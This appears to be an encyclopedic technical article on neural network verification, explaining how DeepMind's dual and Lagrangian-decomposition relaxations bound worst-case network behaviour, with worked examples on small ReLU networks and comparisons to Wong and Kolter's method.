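# Dual, Lagrangian and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification at DeepMind

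## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, such as all images that differ from one photograph by a small amount in each pixel, or all speeds and headings of an approaching aircraft. Unlike testing, a proof also covers the inputs that nobody has tried. Solving the problem exactly is too hard for large networks, so between 2018 and 2021 researchers at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, developed a family of methods that compute a guaranteed bound on the worst case instead.

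For verification, a neural network can be treated as a long formula. It takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and passes them through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a simple function (the activation) to each resulting number. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number inside the network is the value of a neuron. A classifier outputs one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

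Training sets a neural network's weights from examples, which changes what a proof can establish about it. A programmer can prove that a routine computes factorials because mathematics defines the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that no such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, so full correctness cannot be proved for networks that do these things. One can still try to prove narrower properties, such as that a small change to the input does not change the label, that a robot does not exceed a speed limit, or that a system that tracks objects does not place A on B, B on C and C on A.

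### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robustness to small changes is the most studied of these properties because networks violate it easily. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078, about two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the classifier labels the photograph a race car, also with more than 99% confidence.

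An attack is an algorithm that searches for such changes. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical one. It computes the direction in which the error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the nearest permitted input if the step has left the permitted set, and repeats. If the search succeeds, the perturbed input it finds proves that the property is false. A failed search is only weak evidence that the property is true, because the error has many local peaks as a function of the input and the search may have stopped on a low one.

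Several published defences looked robust until other researchers attacked them harder. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that withstood weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, says, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

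A network's true robustness lies between two measures. Attack accuracy, the share of test inputs that a given attack fails to break, is the upper bound. Verified accuracy, the share that a verifier proves correct under every permitted perturbation, is the lower bound. If the two are close, they give a good estimate of how robust the network is. A wide gap may mean a weak attack, a weak verifier or both.

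### The problem as a maximization

A specification is a property that must hold for every input in a stated set, written as a function $F$ of the network's inputs and outputs that must not exceed zero. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, turn the question whether it holds into a search for its largest violation. With $x_0$ for the input, $z_l$ for the values in layer $l$ before the activation $h_l$, and $x_L$ for the output, the problem in slightly generalised form is

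$$\max\; F(x_0,x_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_l=W_l x_l+b_l,\;\; x_{l+1}=h_l(z_l)\;\;(l=0,\dots,L-1),\;\; x_0\in S.$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted inputs, and the equations force the variables to take the values that the network would compute. If the maximum is at most zero, this proves that no input in $S$ violates the specification.

For robustness, $S$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$, and $F$ is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. A classifier with ten labels therefore needs nine maximizations per image, one for each wrong label. The same form can also express other properties, such as robustness to changes in at most $k$ pixels, or the requirement that a predicted quantity never decrease when an input increases.

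An attack that reaches some value of $F$ shows that the maximum is at least that large. A proof requires an upper bound on the maximum. The bound can be larger than the maximum, as long as it is at or below zero.

### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

The obvious approach is to compute the maximum exactly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that for ReLU networks the underlying question, whether a violating input exists, is NP-complete. It is therefore also NP-hard, so a fast method for all instances would quickly solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known.

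Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Give each variable one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$. A clause whose three terms have the values $q_1,q_2,q_3$ becomes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

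which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps a clause with two true terms from counting double. A last neuron adds up the clauses. With $n$ clauses, the specification "the output never reaches $n$" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that settles every specification also settles every 3-SAT puzzle.

A network accepts 0.5 as an input, but 0.5 is neither true nor false, so the proof has to exclude such values. Katz and colleagues added a few neurons to do this. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons let every value between 0 and 1 through, and replaced them with the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The theorem still holds with this correction, and a stronger version shows that the problem is NP-hard even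 for a network with a single hidden layer and one output. Dvijotham and colleagues note that the problem is also NP-hard for one hidden layer of sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions that run from 0 to 1.

The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLUs can be on or off. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero). Once we fix which ones are on, the network is linear, and a linear program (maximizing a linear function under linear constraints) finds the answer in polynomial time. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns.

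NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved several properties of them. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Image classifiers are much larger. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond a few thousand parameters, while methods that compute only a bound handled several hundred thousand.

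A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every property with a proof or a counterexample. Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Reluplex, and on mixed-integer programming are complete but may need exponential time. The DeepMind methods are sound but, in ordinary use, incomplete, because a bound above zero neither proves nor disproves the property. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows three answers from a verifier: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". With an incomplete method, it is easy to misread "unknown" as "violated".

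### Boxes and triangles

Upper bounds come from relaxations. A relaxation is an easier optimization problem that allows everything the network can do and more, so its maximum cannot be lower than the true maximum. The relaxation is tighter when the two maxima are closer.

Nearly every relaxation here starts from intermediate bounds, a lower and an upper limit on the value of each hidden neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to get them. Suppose every component of $x_l$ lies between known limits $\underline{x}_l$ and $\overline{x}_l$. Split the weight matrix into its positive entries $[W_l]_+$ and its negative entries $[W_l]_-$, with zeros elsewhere. Then

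$$\underline{z}_l=[W_l]_+\,\underline{x}_l+[W_l]_-\,\overline{x}_l+b_l,\qquad \overline{z}_l=[W_l]_+\,\overline{x}_l+[W_l]_-\,\underline{x}_l+b_l.$$

The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and the lower limit uses the opposite ones. For $z=2x_1-3x_2+1$ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the limits are $-2$ and $3$. An increasing activation such as the ReLU is then applied to each limit separately, which gives 0 and 3 as the input limits for the next layer. This takes little enough computation to run during training.

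Interval arithmetic has a weakness: it treats neurons as if they could vary independently. Katz and colleagues use as their running example a network with one input and two hidden ReLUs whose output always equals its input. One such network is $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Let $x$ range from $-1$ to $1$, and let the specification be that the output exceeds the input by at most 0.25, so that $F=y-x-0.25$. The true maximum of $F$ is $-0.25$, so the specification holds. Interval arithmetic lets the first ReLU be 1, the second 0 and $x$ equal to $-1$ all at once, which gives an upper bound of 1.75.

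The LP relaxation, which Dvijotham and colleagues trace to work by Ehlers in 2017, keeps more of the link between a neuron's input and its output. Consider a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$ the ReLU is always on, and if $u\le 0$ it is always off; both cases are linear and need no relaxing. If $l<0<u$, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line, and the relaxation replaces it by the smallest triangle that contains it:

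$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

All three conditions are linear, so a linear specification over a box of inputs gives a linear program. In the small example, the triangles reduce the bound on $F$ from 1.75 to 0.25, which is still not enough for a proof. The remaining error occurs at $x=0$, where the triangle allows the first ReLU to return 0.5 instead of 0. A complete method could finish the proof by treating $x\ge 0$ and $x\le 0$ separately. Both ReLUs are linear within each half, so the bound drops to the true value of $-0.25$.

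The triangle's area is $|l|u/2$, so halving both limits reduces it to a quarter. Intermediate bounds therefore strongly affect the final result. Dvijotham and colleagues tighten them by treating a single neuron's value as the objective to maximize, bounding it with the same method they use for the specification, and using the tighter limit in the main problem.

### Prices in place of constraints

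The DeepMind line of work is distinctive in computing bounds with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that penalize broken constraints. By weak duality, replacing a constraint with a penalty for breaking it cannot lower the maximum, because every point that obeyed the constraint is still available and incurs no penalty.

If $x$ and $y$ are each between 0 and 10 and must add up to 10, the maximum of $3x+y$ is 30, at $x=10$ and $y=0$. We can get an upper bound on this maximum by dropping the requirement on the sum and maximizing $3x+y+\mu(10-x-y)$ instead, for some multiplier $\mu$. At $\mu=0$ the maximum is 40, which is a valid but loose bound. At $\mu=1$ the expression reduces to $2x+10$, whose maximum is exactly 30. No choice of $\mu$ gives less than 30, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never invalid. In verification, the constraints treated this way are the network's equations,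 and the result is called a dual bound. Because these equations are not linear, even the best multipliers may leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

### The work at DeepMind

The 2018 dual paper came from five researchers in DeepMind's London office: Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Robert Stanforth, Sven Gowal, Timothy Mann and Pushmeet Kohli. It used Lagrange multipliers to relax the equations of feedforward networks with almost any activation function. In 2019 Chongli Qin, Dvijotham and seven DeepMind colleagues extended verification to specifications that are not linear in the network's output, such as conservation of energy in a learned model of a pendulum. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, built a solver for a tighter relaxation that had been too computationally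 demanding for all but small networks. The solver's memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The team, from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, aimed to verify networks trained without regard to the verification method, which they called verification-agnostic. A year later Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, replaced fixed multipliers with functions of a layer's values to handle networks and inputs that involve randomness. This team was at DeepMind, though Dvijotham by then listed a University of Washington address.

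In a post of 28 March 2019 setting out the group's purpose, Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. Their goal is machine learning systems that are "reliably consistent with desired specifications". They name three routes to it: adversarial testing, training that builds the specification in, and formal verification. They argue for formal verification on the grounds that no amount of testing can guarantee behaviour, and that even a very small probability of failure is unacceptable where a single mistake may have large consequences. The usefulness of a proof depends on how well the specification captures correct behaviour, which they concede is often hard to state precisely. They list learning specifications among the open problems.

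The main technical difficulty was computing tight bounds for large networks, which the abstract of a 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory on the team's work still called a challenge. There are several kinds of evidence on how far the methods succeeded. Proofs establish that the bounds are valid and sometimes how tight they are. Controlled experiments measure the gap between the bounds and the results of attacks on particular networks, and other experiments compare the methods with rival verifiers on shared networks. Judging whether a certificate is useful when nobody has fixed the specification in advance requires experience outside the benchmarks.

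## The dual bound of 2018, step by step

Dvijotham and colleagues work with specifications that are linear in the network's output, $F=c^\top x_L+d$. For robustness, $c$ has a 1 at the wrong label, a $-1$ at the right label and zeros elsewhere. Maximizing a linear function is easy, but the equations that tie the layers together make the problem hard. The method therefore drops those equations and penalizes violations of them instead.

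### Pricing the layer equations

Each layer contributes an affine map, $z_l=W_lx_l+b_l$, and an activation, $x_{l+1}=h_l(z_l)$. Attach a vector of multipliers $\mu_l$ to the affine map and a vector $\lambda_l$ to the activation, with one number per neuron. The relaxed problem is

$$\max\; c^\top h_{L-1}(z_{L-1})+d+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\mu_l^\top(z_l-W_lx_l-b_l)+\sum_{l=0}^{L-2}\lambda_l^\top(x_{l+1}-h_l(z_l)),$$

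where $x_0$ must lie in $S$ and every hidden value must lie between its intermediate bounds, $\underline{z}_l\le z_l\le\overline{z}_l$ and $\underline{x}_l\le x_l\le\overline{x}_l$. Writing the output directly as $h_{L-1}(z_{L-1})$ saves the multipliers for the last activation.

By weak duality, the maximum of this problem is an upper bound on $F$ for any multipliers. The multipliers may be positive or negative, because an equality constraint can be violated in either direction.

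The intermediate bounds are redundant in the exact problem because the equations already imply them, but Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) note in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that they tighten the relaxation. For ReLUs they are necessary. Suppose a neuron contributes $\mu z+\max(0,z)$ to the objective and $z$ is unbounded. If $\mu<0$, the expression grows without limit as $z$ falls, and if $\mu>-1$, it grows without limit as $z$ rises. Every value of $\mu$ meets at least one of these conditions, so no multiplier would give a finite bound.

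### From one maximization to many

With the equations removed, no term of the objective multiplies one variable by another, so the terms can be grouped by variable and each group maximized separately.

For the activations $x_l$ of a hidden layer, the collected terms are linear. Write $q_l=\lambda_{l-1}-W_l^\top\mu_l$ for their coefficients. The best choice sets each component to its upper limit where the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit where it is negative, so that

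$$f_l=[q_l]_+^\top\,\overline{x}_l+[q_l]_-^\top\,\underline{x}_l-b_l^\top\mu_l.$$

As with the weight matrices earlier, $[q]_+$ keeps the positive entries and $[q]_-$ the negative ones.

The activation functions appear only in the terms for $z_l$. They act on each neuron separately, so neuron $k$ of layer $l$ leaves a problem in a single variable:

$$\tilde f_{l,k}=\max_{\underline{z}_{l,k}\le z\le\overline{z}_{l,k}}\;\mu_{l,k}\,z-\lambda_{l,k}\,h_{l,k}(z),$$

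with $\lambda_{L-1}=-c$ in the last layer. Finally, the input leaves

$$f_0=\max_{x_0\in S}\;-(W_0^\top\mu_0)^\top x_0-b_0^\top\mu_0.$$

The dual bound $D(\mu,\lambda)$ is $d$ plus the sum of these pieces. Evaluating it takes little more than one multiplication by each weight matrix. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) calls this separation into pieces the method's crucial property. A linear program for a whole network may need millions of variables and constraints, too many for off-the-shelf solvers, whereas the pieces here have closed forms.

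For a ReLU, $\mu z-\lambda\max(0,z)$ is a line with at most one bend, at zero. Its maximum over an interval lies at an endpoint or at the bend. If the interval contains zero, we compare three numbers:

$$\tilde f=\max\big(\mu\,\underline{z},\;(\mu-\lambda)\,\overline{z},\;0\big).$$

If the ReLU is always on or always off, the two endpoints suffice.

Smooth activations need some calculus. The sigmoid $\sigma$ has slope $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so the objective is flat where $\mu=\lambda\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. That slope never exceeds $\tfrac14$, so flat points exist only if $\lambda\ne0$ and $0<\mu/\lambda\le\tfrac14$. They satisfy

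$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12\Big(1\pm\sqrt{1-4\mu/\lambda}\Big),$$

and applying $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, the inverse of the sigmoid, to the right-hand side gives $z$. The maximum is the largest value among the two endpoints and whichever flat points fall inside the interval. For tanh, the same argument gives the flat points $z=\pm\operatorname{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\mu/\lambda}$ when $0<\mu/\lambda\le1$.

### A network with two ReLUs

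Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let the network compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

There is only one layer, so subscripts here number the inputs and neurons. The true maximum is 2. The sum is $2x_1$ if both ReLUs are on, and $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$ if only one is on, all of which are at most 2.

Interval arithmetic puts both pre-activations, $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, in $[-2,2]$. The activation layer is also the last layer, so $\lambda=-c=(-1,-1)$ is fixed and only the multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the two affine equations remain free. The dual bound is

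$$D(\mu)=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max(-2\mu_k,\;0,\;2+2\mu_k)+|\mu_1+\mu_2|+|\mu_1-\mu_2|.$$

The last two terms come from the input. Over the box, the best $x_1$ earns $|\mu_1+\mu_2|$ and the best $x_2$ earns $|\mu_1-\mu_2|$. With equal multipliers the pieces are:

| $\mu_1=\mu_2$ | first ReLU | second ReLU | input | bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $-1/4$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| $-1/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
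| $-1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

At $\mu=0$, violating the equations carries no penalty, so each ReLU takes its largest value regardless of the other, which gives the interval bound of 4. At $\mu=-\tfrac12$ the bound is $1+1+1=3$. All four bounds are valid, although 6 is too loose to be useful.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3. At $\mu=-\tfrac12$, each neuron's problem has the same value at $z=-2$ and $z=2$. If we weight these endpoints by one quarter and three quarters, the average of $z$ is 1, which agrees with the input $x=(1,0)$, but the average of the ReLU values is 1.5 instead of 1. The multipliers make the equations hold only on average, which does not guarantee an exact bound when the activation is nonlinear.

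### Minimizing the bound

The best bound comes from minimizing $D$ over $\mu$ and $\lambda$. For any fixed hidden values, the relaxed objective is linear in the multipliers. $D$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. The problem is also unconstrained, because the multipliers belong to equations and can take either sign, and the intermediate bounds keep every term of $D$ finite. The size of the problem grows linearly with the number of neurons.

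$D$ has kinks at multipliers where the maximizing point jumps, as at $\mu=-\tfrac12$ in the example. It has no gradient there, so the method uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any one of the linear functions that attain the maximum. The subgradient with respect to $\mu_l$ is $z_l-W_lx_l-b_l$ at the maximizing point, the amount by which that point violates the equation $z_l=W_lx_l+b_l$. The subgradient with respect to $\lambda_l$ is likewise the violation $x_{l+1}-h_l(z_l)$. Each iteration solves the small problems, computes the violations and moves each multiplier a step in the direction opposite to its violation.

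In the example, we start at $\mu=0$. Both ReLU terms are maximized at $z=2$. The input term is zero for every $x$, so we may pick $x=(0,0)$, where both affine maps return 0. The violations are therefore $(2,2)$. A step of size $\tfrac14$ moves $\mu$ to $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and lowers the bound from 4 to 3. A step of size $\tfrac12$ would move $\mu$ too far, to $(-1,-1)$, and raise the bound to 6. Because a step can raise the bound, an implementation keeps the lowest bound found so far.

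The search can stop at any moment because the bound is valid even before the minimum is found. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with most standard relaxations based on linear programming, which return a valid bound only when solved to optimality. According to the paper, the dual simplex method in off-the-shelf solvers also needs a lot of computation to give a tight bound, because each iteration is expensive to compute. Verification often doesn't require the minimum because, given valid intermediate bounds, any multipliers with $D\le0$ prove that the specification holds. Anyone can check this certificate by evaluating $D$ once.

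### Why the best bound equals the LP relaxation

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that if every activation is a ReLU, minimizing $D$ is equivalent to solving the dual of Ehlers's linear program, the one built from triangles. The reason is geometric. The triangle for a ReLU that can switch has corners at $(\underline{z},0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(\overline{z},\overline{z})$, which all lie on the graph of the ReLU. The one-neuron problem maximizes the linear function $\mu z-\lambda x$ over that graph. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so replacing the graph with the triangle leaves the maximum unchanged for any multipliers. After the replacement, the problem is a linear program (if $S$ is a box, for instance), and a linear program's optimum equals its best dual bound.

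The paper's proof reaches the same result algebraically. It assigns separate non-negative multipliers to the triangle's upper edge and lower boundary, then eliminates one of them. Only the difference between the multipliers matters, and that difference is $\lambda$, which can have either sign.

In the two-ReLU example, the input $x=(1,0)$ gives $z_1=z_2=1$, and the triangles allow each ReLU to return $\tfrac24(1+2)=1.5$. The linear program reaches 3, which is also the best dual bound.

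In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that taking the Lagrangian dual of the original, non-convex problem also gives the same bound as relaxing it first and then taking the dual for sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. For these activations, the triangle is replaced by the convex hull of the activation's graph, which is the smallest convex region that contains it. The geometric argument still holds because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

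For ReLU networks, the 2018 dual is therefore a different way to compute a known bound. Optimizing the multipliers cannot close the gap between 3 and 2 with these intermediate bounds. Liu and colleagues attribute the looseness of the triangle relaxation to the dependencies among neurons in the same layer that it leaves out. The 2018 paper's results on exact and near-exact verification apply only to networks with one hidden layer and require strong assumptions.

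### Wong and Kolter's dual

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had started from the same triangles and taken the standard dual of the linear program. The aim was to train networks that are easy to certify. This requires a bound for every training example, so computing the bound should take about as much computation as an ordinary training pass.

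Their dual has constraints. The standard dual lets a hidden variable range freely once its constraints carry multipliers, so its coefficient must vanish or the bound is infinite. In the notation used here, this forces $\lambda_{l-1}=W_l^\top\mu_l$. Wong and Kolter observed that the allowed multipliers can be generated by running backwards through the network, much as training does when it computes gradients. The pass starts with the output coefficients $c$. At each ReLU it scales the arriving coefficient $a$ by a factor:

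- 0 if the ReLU is always off, and 1 if it is always on;
- $\overline{z}/(\overline{z}-\underline{z})$ if the ReLU can switch and $a$ is positive;
- a free number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 if the ReLU can switch and $a$ is negative.

It then multiplies by the transposed weight matrix and moves to the layer below. A positive coefficient requires an upper bound on the ReLU, and the scaling factor is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. A negative coefficient requires a lower bound, and every line through the origin with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU.

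Let $\nu_l$ be the scaled coefficients at layer $l$. If the input may move by at most $\epsilon$ per component from $x^{\mathrm{nom}}$, the bound on $F$ is

$$d+(W_0^\top\nu_0)^\top x^{\mathrm{nom}}+\epsilon\,\|W_0^\top\nu_0\|_1+\sum_l b_l^\top\nu_l-\sum_{\text{switching}}\underline{z}_{l,k}\,[\nu_{l,k}]_+,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. In the two-ReLU example, both coefficients start at 1 and leave the ReLUs as $\tfrac12$. Multiplying by the transposed weights gives $(1,0)$. The input then contributes 1, each ReLU contributes $2\cdot\tfrac12=1$, and the bound is 3. A single pass has found the optimum.

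Setting $\mu_l=-\nu_l$ in the 2018 bound $D$ and choosing $\lambda$ to match gives the same value as Wong and Kolter's formula, so their formula is $D$ evaluated on a restricted family of multipliers. Salman and colleagues likewise recover Wong and Kolter's algorithm from a general dual by setting the dual's multipliers with a backward recursion.

The best $\alpha$ values also reach the optimum of the linear program, but they are harder to find because values from different layers multiply one another along the backward pass, which makes the problem non-convex. Dvijotham and colleagues present their unconstrained convex problem as the way to avoid this difficulty. Wong and Kolter mostly avoid the search by fixing $\alpha=\overline{z}/(\overline{z}-\underline{z})$, which makes the pass linear and the bound quick to compute.

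The fixed choice of $\alpha$ can make the bound loose. For a single neuron with input $x$ between $-1$ and 3, the true maximum of $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0. The rule sets $\alpha=\tfrac34$ and gives a bound of $\tfrac34$, while $\alpha=0$ and interval arithmetic both give the exact answer.

On deeper networks, the triangle relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than intervals do. Wong and Kolter drew random weights for a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, and let each input move by up to 0.05. The first output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, and the triangle relaxation matched that range closely, while naive layer-by-layer intervals put the output between $-11.68$ and 13.47. The relaxation became much looser as they raised the permitted movement to 0.25, because more ReLUs could switch on or off.

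### Other activations and other input sets

The 2018 dual was more general in practice than exact solvers and Wong and Kolter's method, which depended on piecewise linear activations. It requires only that $\mu^\top z-\lambda^\top h(z)$ can be maximized over a box. That covers nearly all common layers, including convolutions, normalization with fixed parameters, and skip connections, which feed a layer's values past the next layer. Max-pooling, which returns the largest of several inputs, does not act on neurons one by one, so the method considers each input in turn as the possible maximum and solves a one-dimensional problem for each.

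An activation without a closed-form solution can still be handled numerically, with some care. The paper mentions a grid search over the interval, but a grid can miss the peak, and an underestimate here would invalidate the certificate. A safer method, which the paper also gives, cuts the interval into pieces $[a,b]$ and bounds each piece by

$$\max(\mu a,\mu b)+\max(-\lambda h(a),-\lambda h(b)).$$

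For an increasing activation this never underestimates, and it becomes as accurate as desired when the pieces shrink.

The same freedom applies to the inputs. The set $S$ enters only through $f_0$, so any bounded set will do if linear functions are easy to maximize over it. For a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x^{\mathrm{nom}}$ in some norm, the answer is

$$f_0=-(W_0^\top\mu_0)^\top x^{\mathrm{nom}}+\epsilon\,\|W_0^\top\mu_0\|_*-b_0^\top\mu_0,$$

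where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which for a box is the sum of absolute values. (The appendix of the 2018 paper omits the radius and the centre from this formula. It also leaves out the inverse sigmoid when it lists the candidate points for that function, and gives both tanh points the same sign.)

$S$ may even be discrete. If the inputs are zeros and ones that mark the edges of a spanning tree in a graph, a standard maximum-spanning-tree algorithm computes $f_0$. If an attacker may change at most $k$ pixels by at most $\epsilon$ each, the best attack on a linear function changes the $k$ pixels whose coefficients are largest in absolute value. The last two terms of the formula for $f_0$ then become $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute values of the entries of $W_0^\top\mu_0$, minus $b_0^\top\mu_0$.

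Suppose at most one input of the two-ReLU network can be nonzero. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ then lie between $-1$ and 1, so the bound at $\mu=0$ is $1+1+0=2$, which is exact. A verifier that replaced the permitted set $S$ with the surrounding box would still give a bound of 3 at best. In general, though, the dual bound can be loose on such sets, because it is the same for $S$ and its convex hull.

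### Rerunning the bound on hidden neurons

The same dual can also tighten the intermediate bounds if the objective is the value of a single hidden neuron. Each run needs only the layers below that neuron. One run gives an upper bound, and a second with the objective's sign reversed gives a lower bound. Either run can stop early and still give a valid bound.

If the output $y$ of the two-ReLU network feeds into one more neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-3.5)$, that neuron's true maximum is 0, because $y$ never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on $y$, so the new neuron's input appears to lie between $-3.5$ and 0.5, and the verifier must use the triangle relaxation for its ReLU. With that triangle the best possible dual bound is 0.375. Running the dual on $y$ first gives an upper bound of 3, so the new neuron's input is at most $-0.5$. The ReLU is then always off and needs no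 triangle, and the bound falls to exactly 0.

The limit on $y$ improved only to 3, not to 2, but that was enough to settle how the next neuron behaves. Tighter limits in early layers can help every later layer in this way, so the computation starts at the input and moves up through the layers. Wong and Kolter compute their one-pass bound in the same order, for all neurons of a layer together.

The method must solve two optimization problems for each hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of neurons. The problems within a layer can be solved in parallel, but the time per bound then determines how large a network the method can handle.

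## Lagrangian decomposition and other ways to solve the linear relaxation

For ReLU networks, the intermediate bounds and the triangles together determine the best value that the 2018 dual can reach. Researchers working on the same relaxation therefore looked for faster ways to reach that value. Speed mattered because solving relaxations of this kind can take a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues used 22 years of processor time to solve them and measure how tight they are.

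Off-the-shelf linear programming solvers are slow here partly because they ignore the network's structure. They often treat a convolution, which applies the same few weights all over an image, as a general matrix full of repeated entries. The 2018 dual method uses this structure, but it searches over two vectors of multipliers per layer, and its bound can stay loose for a long time. When Bunel and colleagues of Oxford and DeepMind ran it on an image classifier trained without any robustness objective, the bound for some images was still loose after 1,040 iterations.

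### One multiplier per layer boundary

Their alternative, Lagrangian decomposition, comes from a 1987 paper by Guignard and Kim. It starts from the relaxed problem, in which a convex hull $C_l$ replaces the graph of each activation in layer $l$. For a ReLU whose input can take either sign, this hull is the triangle. The decomposition then splits the network just before every activation. The first piece contains the input set and the first affine map. Each later piece contains an activation and the affine map that follows it, except the last, which contains the final activation and the objective.

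Neighbouring pieces share the vector $z_l$. Give each its own copy, $z_l^A$ for the piece that computes it and $z_l^B$ for the piece that uses it, and put a price $\rho_l$ on their disagreement:

$$Q(\rho)=\max\; c^\top x_L+d+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\rho_l^\top(z_l^B-z_l^A)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0\in S,\quad z_l^A=W_lx_l+b_l,\quad (z_l^B,x_{l+1})\in C_l.$$

The equations hold exactly within each piece, and the only relaxed constraint is that the copies must agree. By weak duality, $Q(\rho)$ is a valid upper bound for any $\rho$.

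Each piece has a closed-form solution. The input piece is the $f_0$ of the 2018 dual, with $\rho_0$ in place of $\mu_0$. In a later piece, substituting $W_lx_l+b_l$ for $z_l^A$ leaves a constant and gives $x_l$ the coefficients $a_l=-W_l^\top\rho_l$ (for the final activation, the coefficients are $c$). A ReLU that can switch, with price $\rho$ on its input and coefficient $a$ on its output, then contributes

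$$\max_{(z,x)\in\text{triangle}}\;\rho z+ax=\max\big(\rho\,\underline{z},\;0,\;(\rho+a)\,\overline{z}\big),$$

one candidate for each corner. The matrix products are the ones that training uses, forwards for activations and backwards for gradients, so standard deep learning software runs them quickly on a graphics processor (GPU), convolutions included. Bunel and colleagues solved several hundred linear programs at once on a single GPU.

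### Why the new bound is never looser

Take any multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for the 2018 dual and set $\rho=\mu$. For one hidden ReLU, the 2018 dual adds two separate maxima,

$$\max_z\big(\mu z-\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big)+\max_x\,(\lambda+a)\,x,$$

where $z$ and $x$ range over their own intervals. Decomposition maximizes $\mu z+ax$ with $x$ tied to $z$. The $\lambda$ terms cancel when $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and two separate maxima can never add up to less than the joint maximum. Hence $Q(\mu)\le D(\mu,\lambda)$.

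The two are equal if $\lambda=-a$, because the second maximum is then zero. Decomposition is therefore the 2018 dual with $\lambda$ always at its best value for the current $\mu$, so both have the same best bound, but decomposition has only one vector per layer to optimize. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), which also builds a complete verifier on the method, describes decomposition geometrically as a search over a subspace of the 2018 dual's space that always contains an optimum.

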